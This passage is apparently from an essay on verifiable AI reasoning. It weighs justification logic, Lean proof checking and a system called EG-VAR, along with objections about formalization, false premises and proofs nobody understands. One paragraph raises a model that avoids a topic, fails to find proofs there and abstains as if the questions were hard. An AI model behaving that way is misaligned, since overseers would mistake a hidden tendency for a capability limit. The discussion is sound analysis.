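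The third feature is that a reason can support another reason. Suppose an auditor, e, confirms that t is the hospital's reason for C, written e:(t:C) in justification logic. People who trust the auditor can accept t:C without accepting C, as long as the logic treats the auditor's reports as factive and the hospital's reasons as fallible. By contrast, rechecking an EG-VAR proof produces a message on a screen, and someone would have to add the result by hand as a new axiom to use it in another proof.

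Lean can do all of this. A user can define the terms and formulas of justification logic as data and prove its laws. The logic therefore offers a ready-made set of laws and a well-studied theory of their complexity. *Justification Logic of the Lambda Calculus* comes closest to joining the two, since its formulas include typed programs. But its variables don't stay tied to their premises, which makes it a poor choice for tracing evidence.

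It is an open question whether these features would help an AI system in practice. A search of preprints posted since January 2025 found no tested AI system that uses the terms of justification logic directly.

### Objections

Many claims are hard to formalize. A system can prove what a table contains, but "this contract is unfair" has no agreed formula. Perrier found that much of a model's reasoning relies on implicit steps and common sense, and could fully type only about half of it. Ren replies that formalization becomes worth the effort over time, because one list of rules serves every question about a table and more and more data comes with formal descriptions. This argument is convincing for databases, software and mathematics, but a system giving open-ended advice would have to abstain most of the time or prove only the parts that have formulas.

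A critic can also object that a model may find a checked derivation only after it has settled on the answer. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Opus-5.5 easily recognized that the two pixel-drawing programs were equivalent. Its first attempt at a checkable proof assumed a claim about 80.33% of the program statements, and the model needed two more rounds to derive that claim. Across all models, feedback from the checker raised the share of accepted proofs from 56.4% to 80%.

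The objection has less force for EG-VAR. The system reads its answer from the proof, and when Ren changed the tables, the answers changed too. The derivation is therefore a good explanation of why the system gave its answer, even if nobody knows why the network tried "alabama" first. But the network still influences which claims it proves and when it gives up. A model that tended to avoid a topic could fail to find proofs there, and the system would abstain just as it would on hard questions. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) notes that a missing proof can mean that a claim is false, that nobody has formalized it, or that the prover failed.

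Anyone who wants to investigate such a pattern needs to know exactly which system ran. Azarang (2026) examined the documentation of 47 platforms for deploying software and AI systems in *From Traceability to Justifiability*. By default, none of them records a fingerprint of the model version, instructions, tools and settings together, computed from their contents. Many agent platforms assign version numbers, but a version number can stay the same when what it refers to changes.

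False premises are a more serious problem, as EG-VAR's best result shows. In the altered table, Egypt had 12 inhabitants, so EG-VAR proved that Yemen had more people. Sonnet ignored the table and answered correctly about the real world. A derivation that is faithful to its source is only as reliable as that source, and Ren explicitly excludes corrupted data and wrong lifts from the guarantee. Models also did most of the auditing. One drafted the lifts, another reviewed them, and Ren looked at overall acceptance rates and recurring faults without editing individual entries. Still, the derivation identifies the cell and the lift it depends on, so someone who doubts the number 12 knows where to look and, after correcting it, can find every answer that used it.

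Finally, a proof can be correct and still teach nobody anything, like a 13-million-line proof that only a computer can read. The organizers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, adopted a rule for 2027 that each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work, because AI has made it easy to write papers without understanding them. It is sensible to require understanding as well as correctness, because a proof-checking kernel can't test for understanding.

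A checked derivation can make understanding easier if it has the right structure. Opus-5.5's finished proof about the pixel programs has 87 steps, but Wang and colleagues outline it in eight lines. The central idea is a single statement of the three cases that the informal arguments left out. A reader who understands those cases knows why the programs agree and can leave the remaining steps to the checker.
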